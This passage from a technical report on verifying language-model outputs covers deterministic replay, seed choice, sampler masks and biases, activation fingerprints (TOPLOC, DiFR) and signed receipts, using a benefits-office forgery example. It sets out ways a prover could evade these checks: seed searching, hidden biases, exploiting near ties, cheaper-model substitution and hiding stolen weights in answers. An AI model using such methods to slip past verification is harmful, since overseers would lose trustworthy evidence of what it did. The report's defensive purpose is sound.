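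The engine is based on llama.cpp, whose numerical code is small enough to audit. EigenAI adds its own matrix kernels, which assign each part of the result to a fixed group of threads, add partial sums in a fixed tree and never use atomic additions. Alves and colleagues say these kernels reach 95–98% of cuBLAS's throughput on H100-class GPUs. That figure covers only the kernels, so it doesn't show how fast the whole service is compared with an engine such as vLLM.

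The company's main test used 1,000 prompts on two separate H100 machines and hashed the prompt, scores and tokens together. Every digest matched across 10,000 runs, but none matched between an A100 and an H100. The scores differed by only about one part in ten million, which is enough to change the digest even if the text stays the same. The company was testing its own product, but its results agree with Cankaya's finding that results stay the same when conditions are fixed.

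The larger burden is operational, because a verifier has to own or rent the same GPU product and install the same driver. If a security fix requires a new driver, the verifier still needs the old one to check old records.

### Kernels that give the same result in any batch

A service with many customers can't easily hold its batch size constant. It can instead record the size at every step, as Cankaya proposes, or use batch-invariant kernels, which process each request the same way no matter how many others are in the batch.

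Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, popularised such kernels in 2025. It obtained bit-identical outputs from Qwen3-8B in 1,000 repeated runs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The paper reports that the baseline implementation reduced throughput by about 61.5%, whereas Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of roughly 20% for matrix multiplication alone. According to Cankaya, DeepSeek claims that the newer kernels in its V4 model add minimal overhead.

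*LLM-42* (2026) limits the extra work of ensuring determinism to requests that need it. Its engine generates tokens with ordinary fast kernels, then recomputes them in blocks of a fixed shape. It goes back to correct any tokens that differ, and releases tokens to the user only after this check.

Even with batch-invariant operations, it is still necessary to record how the GPUs share the model. Tensor parallelism, which splits each layer's matrices among several GPUs, changes how the partial sums combine. In the Qwen3-8B test with 12 combinations, batch-invariant operations reduced the average number of different outputs from 12.00 to 7.87. The average fell to one only when the engine also used kernels designed to give the same result for any number of GPUs.

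Batch invariance is a disadvantage for some auditors because, as Cankaya points out, it makes the batch size undetectable from the outputs. With ordinary kernels, processing secret requests alongside declared ones often changes the rounding of the declared ones, so an exact replay at the declared batch size fails. With batch-invariant kernels, the replay succeeds despite the secret requests. This could matter to a government checking how a developer uses its chips, though not to a customer disputing one answer. Cankaya suggests that such a developer could be required to use kernels whose results depend on the batch size. Even then, secret requests could escape notice, because some changes in batch size leave the numbers unchanged, particularly with long prompts.

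### Proving that the engine is deterministic

An engine's scores can also vary when its "deterministic" setting is on. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode on an H200. They changed the batch size, and they also compared scores from generating a text token by token with scores from reading the same text all at once. An auditor may prefer the second method for checking a recorded answer because it is faster. The table gives the number of comparisons in which every score matched bit for bit.

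| Engine, mode and attention software | Llama 3.1 8B: batch (of 296) | Llama 3.1 8B: generating v. reading (of 384) | Gemma 3 4B: batch (of 296) | Gemma 3 4B: generating v. reading (of 384) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 | 53 | 70 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 384 | 193 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 384 | 242 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 296 | 384 | 206 | 5 |
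| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 3 | 256 | 3 |
| Vosti | 296 | 384 | 296 | 384 |

Both vLLM modes that passed every test on Llama failed some on Gemma. Qin and colleagues traced part of the problem to FlashAttention 3, where the longest text in a batch affects how all the texts are processed. They describe the mismatches as limits of scope, not necessarily bugs. Naming the mode in a record is therefore not enough to justify leaving out the batch size.

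Vosti, the last engine in the table, comes with a machine-checked proof. The property it proves is that if two requests have the same prompt and the same initial sampler state, then

ℓₖ = ℓₖ′ for every output position k that both reach,

where ℓₖ and ℓₖ′ are the two lists of token scores and the equality is bit for bit. This has to hold whatever else the engine is processing and whatever its cache contains, provided the model and deployment stay the same.

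The proof has two parts. The first shows by induction that every cached value equals what the engine would get by recomputing the corresponding prefix from scratch. This is true of an empty cache, and each further step preserves it and produces scores that depend only on the request's own tokens. The second part covers the kernels. For matrix multiplication, a program proves that one token's row goes through the same operations in the same order whether it is processed alone or in a batch of any size.

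To make the proof possible, Vosti selects its kernels at startup and never tunes them while running. If it has no approved configuration for a request, it refuses to run. It passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models.

A record made with such an engine could omit most of the run-time state that Verma lists, including the batch, the cache and the order of requests. One drawback is speed. Vosti generated tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it read prompts more slowly than vLLM or SGLang. In a simulated series of long conversations, it was slower than both engines' default modes and SGLang's deterministic modes. Its 14,000 lines of engine code also required about 65,000 lines of proof, although checking the proof takes under a minute.

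The proof relies on the Triton compiler, the GPU and some of the verification software being correct. It covers a single GPU and excludes mixture-of-experts models. It also doesn't show that Vosti computes the intended model, so the auditor still needs a reference value for the engine.

### When the hardware is no longer available

An exact replay needs the GPU product named in the record, or something that rounds identically. Data centres replace GPUs as better ones appear, but a legal dispute may arise years after the output. If nobody can still obtain the recorded product or an equivalent, an auditor cannot check the record by replaying the computation, even if the record is complete.

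A successor GPU may round the same way as its predecessor, as the H200 did with the H100, but the A100 and A40 show that even related GPUs can differ. The simplest solution is for an archive to keep a few working machines with their drivers and containers, though the machines will eventually fail.

Emulation can last longer than the hardware, but someone has to prepare it while the hardware still exists. Cankaya's emulator uses tables measured on real GPUs and a catalogue that lists which kernel cuBLAS selects for each matrix shape, built once for each product. If nobody makes these before the last cards disappear, the archived software won't be enough to emulate them.

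Running an emulator seems to take a manageable amount of compute. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, would take about three server processors a full day, and that copying the exact order of additions probably multiplies this by at least ten. At that rate, one disputed sequence would take at least 13 minutes on one processor. These figures are calculated from peak processor speeds, and nobody has yet demonstrated such a check on a model of that size.

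An operator can also use kernels that give the same result on different GPUs. Cooper and colleagues built such kernels for a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Their kernels use only basic 32-bit operations whose rounding a public standard defines, and the order of addition depends only on the matrix shape. The results were bit-identical on an A100, an L40S and an H100 in all seven cases tested. Attention and some smaller operations still use the engine's own code, whose results could differ between GPUs. The operator has to choose these kernels before producing the output because they round differently from the usual ones.

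Without the original hardware, an emulator or portable kernels, the auditor has to accept approximate agreement, which hides some changes. Cankaya compared the discrepancies caused by errors in the record with the ordinary difference between an A100 and an H100. Recording the wrong 4-bit format produced a discrepancy 21 to 27 times as large as the hardware difference, and recording the wrong attention software produced one 5 to 10 times as large. Recording the wrong batch size, or the wrong number of GPUs sharing each layer, produced a discrepancy about equal to the hardware difference, so the auditor couldn't tell it from ordinary rounding differences.

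## Sampling rules, seeds and checks that allow for rounding

Even if the recorded weights, engine and GPU reproduce every score exactly, the sampler still has to turn the scores into a token. A prover who can choose part of the sampler after the fact can make a genuine model produce a different answer.

### How the sampler picks a token

Suppose the benefits office's model gives "deny" a probability of 98% and "approve" 2% at temperature 1, so their scores are 3.9 points apart. Temperature 2 halves that gap and raises "approve" to 12.5%. With a top-p of 0.95 at temperature 1, no random draw can produce "approve", because "deny" alone reaches the 95% and top-p removes everything else.

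The order of these steps also matters. *DiFR*, a paper on checking outputs despite rounding, describes a sampler that trims the list of tokens before applying the temperature. With temperature 2 and top-p 0.95, it keeps only "deny". An engine that applies the temperature first gives the two words probabilities of 87.5% and 12.5%, so it keeps both. A record that lists the two settings but not their order is consistent with either engine.

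Engines also use the seed in different ways. Hugging Face's Transformers library lays the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it. If "deny" comes first, it covers 0 to 0.98, and a draw of 0.985 gives "approve". vLLM instead adds random noise to every score and takes the highest total:

t = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ),

where ℓᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is noise from a Gumbel distribution. With noise of this particular shape, each token wins exactly as often as its probability requires. The two methods give the same probabilities, but the same seed can give different tokens. The record therefore needs the method, the random number generator, and the rule that turns one seed into a separate draw for each token.

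### Searching for a convenient seed

If the record covers everything except the choice of seed, the official can try seeds until the model answers "approve". An output with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so if "approve" has a probability of 2%, it takes an average of 50 tries. With 150 tries, the official succeeds about 95% of the time. At temperature 2, the average falls to 8 tries.

The official then records the successful seed. An auditor's replay matches bit for bit, because the claimed stack does give "approve" with that seed. The only false part is the impression that the seed was chosen at random.

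A specific longer text takes more tries to produce, because p is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A text of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, takes about a million tries. But the official only has to run the model once over the desired text to get the probabilities at every position. After that, testing a seed requires only the sampler's random numbers. The official can also drop a seed at the first wrong token, which comes after two tokens on average, so an ordinary computer can test a million seeds quickly.

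At the same rate, a text of 200 tokens would take 2²⁰⁰ tries, which is impossible. But the official rarely needs one exact text. If 2% of the answers the model might give end in approval, the official will need to generate about 50 complete answers to get one that does.

### Taking the choice of seed away from the prover

Solberg's Sable system derives the seed from values that the server can't choose freely:

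r = SHA-256("seed" ‖ n ‖ C ‖ SHA-256(x) ‖ policy).

Here ‖ means joining the values, n is a nonce (a 256-bit random number that the client supplies), C is the commitment to the weights and x is the prompt. The policy contains the temperature, the maximum length and the stop tokens. For output token t, the sampler hashes r with t and uses 30 bits of the result as its random number.

If the server changes the temperature or adds a blank line to the system prompt, it gets a new seed and so another try. The client has to check that the prompt and the policy are the agreed ones, which is another reason it must see the full prompt.

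The server can still search for a particular output by refusing to answer. It can compute the output for the client's nonce, falsely report a failure if the output isn't one its operator wants, and wait for the client to retry with a new nonce. Getting an output that has a 2% probability would take 49 refusals on average. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals for each prompt, or send nonces only under a commitment that obliges the server to answer.

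A client with a copy of an open-weight model can also test nonces privately until one produces the output they want, then send it to the server. If the benefits office rents its model from a provider, the office is the client, so the nonce protects the provider's reputation but not the applicant. In that case, the nonce should come from someone with no stake in the answer. Or the office and the applicant could each publish a digest of a random number, reveal the numbers once both digests are public, and hash the two numbers together to make the nonce. Greedy decoding avoids the problem because it involves no random sampling.

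### Masks and biases

Software can also change the scores before they reach the sampler. A bias adds a fixed number to the score of a specified token. A mask sets the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity so the sampler can't pick them. Services use masks for legitimate purposes, such as making a model produce valid JSON (a structured data format) or choose from a fixed list of answers.

If the record doesn't cover the biases, the official can add 4 points to "approve". This exceeds the 3.9-point lead of "deny", so greedy decoding picks "approve", and a replay with the same bias will match. A mask gives the official even more control, because allowing only one token at each step determines the whole text. The acceptance set then contains every text that can be formed from the tokenizer's vocabulary within the length limit. The model still computes genuine scores, but they don't affect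 the answer.

Forbidding a single word is harder to notice, since the model writes everything else. If a mask removes "deny", the model continues with another word and the answer reads naturally. An operator can also use a mask to disown a genuine output. If the model did write "deny", the operator can claim that a mask had excluded that word, and a replay using that mask will then fail to reproduce the output.

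The record should contain the list of biases, repetition penalties such as Ollama's, and the grammar or schema that defines the mask by describing the permitted format. It should also include the version of the software that turns this description into a set of allowed tokens, because two versions might treat a space or a quotation mark differently. An auditor who has the mask can replay the request without it and see whether the mask changed the decision or only the format.

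### Reading the recorded answer in one pass

A verifier who doesn't have the GPU product named in the record will often get a different text when generating the answer again, even if the record is accurate. The verifier can instead feed the prompt and the recorded output through the model together (prefill). This gives the model's scores at every position, each based on the recorded tokens before it, so a difference at one position doesn't spread to the others.

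According to *DiFR*, prefill also has three to five times the throughput of generation, because the GPU processes many tokens at once. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for checking models that run on strangers' computers, puts the cost of verification at about 1% of the cost of inference. Its formula sets this ratio equal to the prompt's share of all tokens, so it gives 1% only if the output is 99 times as long as the prompt.

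### TOPLOC: comparing the largest activations

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare numbers from inside the model. Just before a model computes its token scores, its last layer produces a list of numbers called activations. For Llama 3.1 8B, there are 4,096 of them per token. The provider makes a compact fingerprint of these activations while generating the answer, in three steps:

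1. After every 32 new tokens, take the 128 activations with the largest magnitude and note their positions in the list.
2. Find a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value.
3. Store the polynomial's 128 coefficients.

The polynomial saves space because it preserves the activation values without storing their positions. For example, if the largest activations were 4 at position 3 and 10 at position 5, both would lie on the line y = 3x − 5, so storing 3 and −5 would be enough. TOPLOC uses modular arithmetic so that rounding can't affect the polynomial, and it first reduces the positions to smaller numbers that remain distinct. A fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token, roughly a thousandth of what the full activations would take.

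The verifier runs the recorded text through the model, finds the 128 largest activations and evaluates the stored polynomial at their positions. If a position was also among the provider's 128 largest, the polynomial returns the provider's value. Otherwise it returns an essentially arbitrary number. Computers store a number as a mantissa times two raised to an exponent, so 5.5 is 1.375 × 2², and the verifier compares the two parts separately. The fingerprint passes if no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ and the mantissas of the remaining values are close on average.

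The method uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues compared activations at the 2,048th token for 2,000 prompts. The exponents matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest activations and 91.5% of all 4,096.

They then tested whether the limit of 38 distinguished honest runs from dishonest ones. The tests of honest runs used Llama 3.1 8B, INTELLECT-1 and Gemma 2 9B, and the tests of model swaps also used Llama 3.1 70B.

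| What differed between provider and verifier | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| GPU type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Attention software | At most 28 |
| A system prompt hidden from the verifier | At least 67 |
| The model | At least 125 |

The check raised no false alarms and detected every change, even a short hidden instruction to praise tacos. In a timing comparison using Llama 2 13B, making the fingerprints took 0.26 milliseconds per token and validation took 81 milliseconds.

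However, Ong and colleagues chose the limits after looking at these same error statistics, so the perfect score doesn't show how the limits would perform on new models. They also say that 8-bit and 16-bit inference differ by only a small margin, and that small changes to a prompt or slight further training are much harder to detect. *DiFR* found that TOPLOC's single set of limits failed to detect quantisation.

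The fingerprint also does not cover anything applied after the last layer, including the temperature, seed, mask and bias. A forged "approve" therefore passes if the provider makes the fingerprints from the text that contains it.

### Token-DiFR: comparing the chosen tokens

*DiFR*'s main method, Token-DiFR, checks the sampler as well. It requires the provider to use a known seed and a known sampling method. For each recorded token, the verifier takes the scores from a trusted copy of the model, recreates the random noise from the seed, and works out which token the trusted copy would have picked. It then calculates the gap

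δ = (ℓ_v + T·g_v) − (ℓ_c + T·g_c),

where v is the verifier's token and c is the one the provider claims. If they are the same, δ is 0.

Suppose "deny" has a score of 10.0 and noise of 0.4, and "approve" has a score of 6.1 and noise of 1.2. At temperature 1, the totals are 10.4 and 7.3. If the record lists "approve" as the output, the gap is 3.1. Rounding usually changes a choice only when two totals are almost equal, so a mismatch in an honest run should have a gap close to zero. If top-k or top-p would have removed the recorded token, the gap is infinite, and the verifier replaces it with a fixed maximum. The verifier then averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

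*DiFR* tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 output tokens each. Over 98% of honest tokens matched exactly. The table shows how well the average gap separated faulty batches from honest ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three to check. It covers only thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

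| Tokens checked | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

The paper's main figure for 4-bit weights, above 0.999 with 300 tokens, also includes results at thresholds that give more false alarms. The small temperature change went undetected when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU set-ups, but a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when the verifier used the same GPU type and engine as the provider.

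Knowing the seed makes the test harder to cheat. Without it, a verifier can measure only how probable the recorded tokens were on average, and a provider with quantised weights can adjust its temperature until that average looks right. In *DiFR*'s tests, this adjustment reduced the simpler check to near chance, while Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still worked.

With Token-DiFR, the provider sends only the seed in addition to its usual output, and the verifier runs one prefill. A second method, Activation-DiFR, is closer to TOPLOC. The provider and verifier each multiply their activations by the same random matrix, which compresses thousands of numbers into a handful, and the verifier measures the distance between the two results. This method distinguished 4-bit weights from the claimed weights almost perfectly with two tokens, and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.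 Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check the sampler.

At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so anyone can use Token-DiFR without the provider's help. In November 2025, *DiFR* checked five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using about half a million tokens from each. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. But Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. Without a record of the template, the test couldn't distinguish a different template from worse arithmetic. A dishonest provider could also pass the test by serving the genuine model only for requests at temperature zero.

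### What a tolerance leaves open

The average gap is useful for judging a service, but it can hide one forged word. A single gap of 3.1 in a 1,000-token answer raises the average by only 0.003, whereas 4-bit weights raised Llama 3.1 8B's average to about 0.04. An auditor checking one disputed answer needs to look at the gap for the word that matters.

*DiFR*'s honest runs suggest how large an ordinary gap is. When Llama 3.1 8B ran on an A100, the verifier's top-k and top-p settings excluded about 4 tokens in 10,000. Among the rest, the gap exceeded 0.12 for 1 token in 1,000 and 1.77 for 1 in 10,000. A gap of 3.1 at the word "approve" would therefore be strong evidence of forgery, provided the auditor chose that word before looking at the gaps, because some token in a long enough honest text will have a large gap.

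If two tokens are nearly tied, however, the prover can choose either and still pass the check. If this happens at 2% of the positions in a 1,000-token answer, those 20 positions allow about a million combinations, enough to send a six-digit number to someone who knows the code. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate that such checks can limit an attacker who hides stolen model weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B's answers to less than 0.5% of the information the answers could carry without them. This would slow the theft more than 200-fold.

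The official can also use near ties to steer an answer, because each choice changes the text that follows. If 2% of the possible continuations end in "approve", the official needs to try about 50 of them, and six near ties with two options each give 64. A tolerance can therefore allow the search that Sable's seed rule prevents. In practice the official would probably need more than six near ties, since texts that differ in one early word often reach the same conclusion.

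### When a cheaper model writes the text

Fingerprints of activations can't show which model wrote a text. A provider can have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over the finished text to make fingerprints that match the verifier's. This saves the provider money because prefill is cheaper than generation. An official could use the same method to pass off a text typed by hand as the model's output. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. *DiFR* describes such fingerprints as evidence that the model could process the text, not that it generated it.

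Ong and colleagues call this speculative decoding, but the term usually means a legitimate way to speed up a model, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the draft model gave a token probability p and the large model gives it q, the engine always keeps the token when q is at least p, and otherwise keeps it with probability q/p. When it rejects a token, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which q exceeds p, with probability proportional to q − p.

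Suppose the draft model gives "approve" a probability of 10% and "deny" 90%, while the large model gives them 2% and 98%. The draft model proposes "approve" 10% of the time, and the engine keeps one in five of these proposals, so "approve" is output 2% of the time. The engine replaces the others with "deny", which raises "deny" to 98%. The final probabilities are exactly those of the large model, even though the draft model proposed most of the words.

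Speculative decoding is legitimate because the large model can reject any token the draft model proposes. If the large model only reads the finished text, its probabilities never affect the answer. A verifier needs to know which case applies. An honest provider that uses speculative decoding can also fail an ordinary check, because the sampler uses its random numbers differently. *DiFR* proposes recording whether each token was an accepted proposal, a replacement, or the extra token that the large model adds when it accepts every proposal. The verifier then runs both models and checks each token under the matching rule, so the record has to cover the draft model too. The paper doesn't test this scheme.

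VeriLLM is designed to catch providers that run a smaller or quantised model, or invent the activations they report. Providers first commit to their activations and sign the commitment. Randomly chosen verifiers then run the whole text through the claimed model and compare sampled values with the provider's, allowing differences within limits set from measurements on real hardware. If someone disputes the result, a new group of verifiers repeats the check once. Wang and colleagues assume that most verifiers in the network as a whole are honest.

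Comparing activations exposes a provider that invented them or took them from a smaller model. But comparison alone can't expose a provider that ran the claimed model on borrowed text, because those activations are real. Rounding might help to detect this, because generating a text and reading it often give slightly different numbers, as Qin and colleagues found with vLLM's default mode. A provider that only read the text might match the verifier's numbers suspiciously well. It could hide this by adding a little noise, though, so checking for such a match would catch only a careless provider.

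A fixed seed gives a stronger test. The small model's text would have to match the tokens the large model would have picked with the same noise, and over a long answer it normally won't. The provider could replace every token that differs, but it would then be serving the large model's output. If the check allows a tolerance, the provider can keep the small model's token wherever the gap is small enough to pass, and so avoid some of the work of correcting the text.

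### Exact or tolerant checking

The case for tolerant checking is mainly practical. Providers use different GPUs and engines, and customers may want to compare several providers against one reference. Token-DiFR works with unmodified vLLM and can detect unintended faults. *DiFR* cites a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks. A tolerant check doesn't need to verify every token conclusively, because a persistent fault affects thousands of them.

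The weakness is that someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. When *DiFR* ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with Hugging Face's library instead of vLLM, the differences were about as large as those from an 8-bit cache, even though both programs were supposed to run the same model at the same precision. A tolerance wide enough to accept both programs would also have accepted the 8-bit cache, so *DiFR* left the Hugging Face runs out of its main set of honest results.

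Exact checking avoids that decision, and a prover can't exploit near ties. But it requires either the recorded hardware conditions, as in Cankaya's experiments, or a model whose arithmetic produces no rounding differences. Solberg's Sable takes the second approach by replacing the floating-point model with one that uses only integers. On a standard collection of text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions, and it predicted the text somewhat less well. The effect on tasks seems smaller, since integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge test and on school mathematics. But a provider using this method has to serve the integer version, and a successful check doesn't establish what the original model would have answered.

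For a single contested decision, the auditor should use exact replay if the recorded GPU product is still available. If it isn't, the auditor can list the near ties in the answer and continue the text from the alternative token at each one. If all the continuations end in "deny", the tolerance probably didn't affect the decision. If some end in "approve", the auditor can't tell from this check whether rounding or the official determined the decision.

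## What signed receipts and cryptographic proofs cover

Customers of a closed service cannot replay an answer, either exactly or within a tolerance, because they have neither the weights nor the full prompt. They can instead ask for a signed receipt, which attests to one response, or a cryptographic proof, which lets anyone check a mathematical statement about the computation without repeating it. A receipt takes almost no computing to produce, but the customer has to trust whoever signs it. A proof requires less trust but far more computing, and the statement it proves may not be the one the customer cares about.

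EigenAI, the inference service that Alves and colleagues describe, signs a receipt that others can challenge by replay. *AEX* adds a signed statement to ordinary API responses. Two other receipts come from Internet-Drafts, which are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a body that sets internet standards. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) defines a receipt for models that run inside trusted hardware, and *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) defines a smaller one for any service. Both drafts are proposals by individuals, not standards, and the versions described here (both numbered 02) date from July and August 2026.

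One of the two proof systems is by Lim and Yong. The other is FlashProve-Next, from a November 2026 preprint by Song alone that has not been peer reviewed.

In the table, "covered" means the scheme requires a value that fixes the component, "optional" means it allows one, and "absent" means it has none.

| Component | EigenAI | *AEX* | Tsyrulnikov | Chueayen | Lim and Yong | Song |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
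| Weights | Optional (identifier required) | Absent | Covered | Absent (name only) | Covered, except normalisation | Covered |
| Tokenizer | Optional | Absent | Optional | Absent | Absent | Covered |
| Template and hidden prompt | Optional | Optional (declared changes only) | Template optional, hidden prompt absent | Absent | Absent (but prompt tokens are public) | Covered |
| Engine | Covered | Absent | Covered on AWS, optional on Intel | Absent | Absent | Absent (rounding limits only) |
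| Hardware | Covered | Absent | CPU covered, GPU absent | Absent | Absent | Absent (rounding limits only) |
| Sampler | Covered | Optional (settings in the request) | Optional (settings in the request) | Optional (settings in the request) | Absent (always greedy) | Covered |
| Request | Covered | Covered, in full or in part | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Output | Covered | Covered | Covered | Absent | Covered | Covered |

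EigenAI's optional entries depend on how the operator packages the software. The container's digest covers every file in the container, including the weights, tokenizer and template if the operator puts them there. The receipt has no separate field for the tokenizer or template, and its model identifier doesn't have to be a digest.

### What each signature shows

Chueayen's receipt contains a digest of the request, the model's name, a list of policies, a timestamp and an outcome. The outcome records only whether the issuer (the party that signs) let the request through to the model or blocked it. If the benefits office's model outputs "deny" and an official changes the stored text to "approve", the receipt still matches, because it contains nothing about the answer. The model's name is a string the issuer typed, and Chueayen lists "that the claimed model ran" among the things a valid receipt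 does not establish.

*AEX* covers the answer as well. The issuer hashes the customer's request and the response, then signs both digests. The customer chooses whether the request digest covers the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. If it covers only certain fields, it also records which of them were missing. A customer who lists the temperature but doesn't set it can therefore detect a gateway that inserts its own value.

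Many services send a response in pieces as the model writes it. *AEX* links the pieces in a chain,

kᵢ = H(kᵢ₋₁, hᵢ),

where H is a hash function, hᵢ is the digest of piece i together with its number, and k₀ is a digest derived from the request. The issuer signs the last value. Changing, removing or reordering any piece changes that value, so the official in the payment example could not cut "Approved only if the director signs" to "Approved" and keep a valid signature, unless the official also held the signing key.

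Signed receipts are most useful against intermediaries. *AEX* cites an audit that found 17 unofficial API resellers in use across 187 research papers. If the real provider signed its responses, a reseller that substituted a cheaper model would have no valid signature to pass on. The signature does not protect against substitution by the provider itself. *AEX* states that it does not prove which weights or hardware produced the answer, or that there was no hidden prompt. An issuer can add a digest of the rewritten request, but the digest covers only the rewriting that the issuer chooses to declare.

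Tsyrulnikov's receipt adds a digest of the model's files. The issuer can compute it from the weight files alone or from a manifest, which may also list the tokenizer and configuration files. Tsyrulnikov classifies every field by how someone else could confirm it. A customer can recompute the request and response digests from their own copies and compare the model digest with the publisher's. But nothing outside the receipt supports the model's name, the time of the run or how long it took.

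As with any file digest, a match doesn't show that the engine loaded those files or ran them unquantised. The request digest may also cover different bytes from those the model read, because the software can hash the request before the template and tokenizer process it. The receipt is therefore only as reliable as the software that fills it in. Tsyrulnikov's answer is to run that software in a trusted execution environment, whose chip signs measurements of the software. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker and confirm that the receipt-signing key belongs to the measured software, because otherwise someone who stole the key could sign receipts from another machine.

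Tsyrulnikov leaves the temperature, seed and stop sequences to a possible later version and expects little from them, arguing that GPU inference doesn't repeat bit for bit, so a verifier generally couldn't recompute the answer to confirm that the software used those settings. That seems too pessimistic, because EigenAI's replays matched in every run on fixed hardware, and Token-DiFR can check a seed even when the hardware differs. A recorded seed becomes useful once the record also fixes the weights, prompt and engine.

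EigenAI designed its receipt for replay. The client signs a request that includes all the pinned settings and, optionally, a Merkle root for any outside documents or tool results that the prompt refers to. The operator runs the request, publishes an encrypted copy of the request and output, and signs a receipt with digests of both. Alves and colleagues give three slightly different lists of the receipt's fields, and only one includes the GPU architecture, but the request digest covers the architecture anyway.

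The operator's signature shows only that the operator claimed this output for this request. The evidence comes from the challenge process. For a fixed period after publication, anyone can demand a replay by a committee of verifiers who have deposited money they could lose. Each verifier compares its output with the operator's byte for byte, and a two-thirds vote decides. An operator that loses the vote forfeits part of its own deposit. Alves and colleagues write that one honest replica is enough to detect fraud, but one honest verifier can't win the vote. The customer must trust that verifiers with at least two-thirds of the deposits are honest, that their trusted hardware is sound, and that the published data stays available.

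### Late audits and missing receipts

Receipts are weaker evidence for an auditor who arrives months later than for the customer who made the request. Tsyrulnikov's receipt can include a nonce from the customer, which shows the customer that the receipt is new, but an auditor who never saw the nonce being issued learns nothing from it. The timestamp doesn't help either, because the issuer chooses it in both drafts. Chueayen adds that if someone steals a signing key, the format provides no way to tell genuine old receipts from backdated forgeries. In EigenAI, an applicant who appeals after the challenge period can no longer trigger a vote.

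An auditor also can't easily tell whether any receipts are missing. If the official searches for a seed that gives "approve" and the service signs a receipt for every run, the official can keep the one that helps and throw away the rest. The remaining receipt is genuine in every field. Tsyrulnikov's format includes a counter, but it restarts whenever the software does, and a complete-looking series doesn't prove that the office handed over every receipt. Both drafts leave the problem to outside mechanisms. One option is a log run by someone else, with a rule that an answer is valid only if its receipt is in the log. The auditor could then see every attempt.

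Someone could guess a short answer from its published receipt by trying likely answers such as "approve" and "deny", just as they could guess a secret prompt from its plain digest. Tsyrulnikov suggests the same remedy, a secret random value. The applicant then needs both the text and that value to check the receipt, so the issuer must have a way to give the applicant the value.

### Proving a random sample of the computation

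In Lim and Yong's system, the verifier doesn't have to trust the provider's account of the calculation. The system works in four steps:

1. The provider runs the model and divides the calculation into chunks, about two for each layer. Llama 2 70B gives 163 chunks.
2. It commits to the values that pass from each chunk to the next. After this it can't change them.
3. A random challenge selects some of the chunks.
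4. The provider proves that the selected chunks are correct, along with the chunks at either end, which tie the calculation to the prompt and the answer.

The commitment in step 2 doesn't show that the values are right. A chunk that nobody selects can contain anything. If b of the M interior chunks are false and the challenge selects s of them, the chance of selecting at least one false chunk is

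p = 1 − C(M − b, s) / C(M, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. In the test on Llama 2 70B, M was 161 and s was 3. The chance of catching one false chunk was therefore 3/161, or 1.9%. With 20 chunks selected, it would have been 12.4%.

One false chunk may be enough to change a decision. Suppose the official replaces the values passed between two late chunks with those from the run of an approved application of the same length, then computes the rest correctly. Every chunk after the switch is valid, and the model ends with "approve". Only the chunk just before the switch is false, because its output doesn't follow from its input.

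Repeated audits help if a provider uses the same false chunk in every request. Lim and Yong calculate that 37 independent audits would have a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 audits a 95% chance. That could deter a provider from taking shortcuts on every request. A single contested answer has only one calculation to check, so a 95% chance of catching a false chunk would require selecting 153 of the 161 interior chunks.

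A verifier can ask for proofs of more chunks later, up to all of them, without a new commitment. Proving five chunks of the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,259 seconds, and checking the proof took 46 seconds without the weights. At the same average rate, proving all 163 chunks would take roughly 11 hours. That is a long time for a chat message but could be reasonable for a legal dispute, if the provider has kept the intermediate values or can reproduce them.

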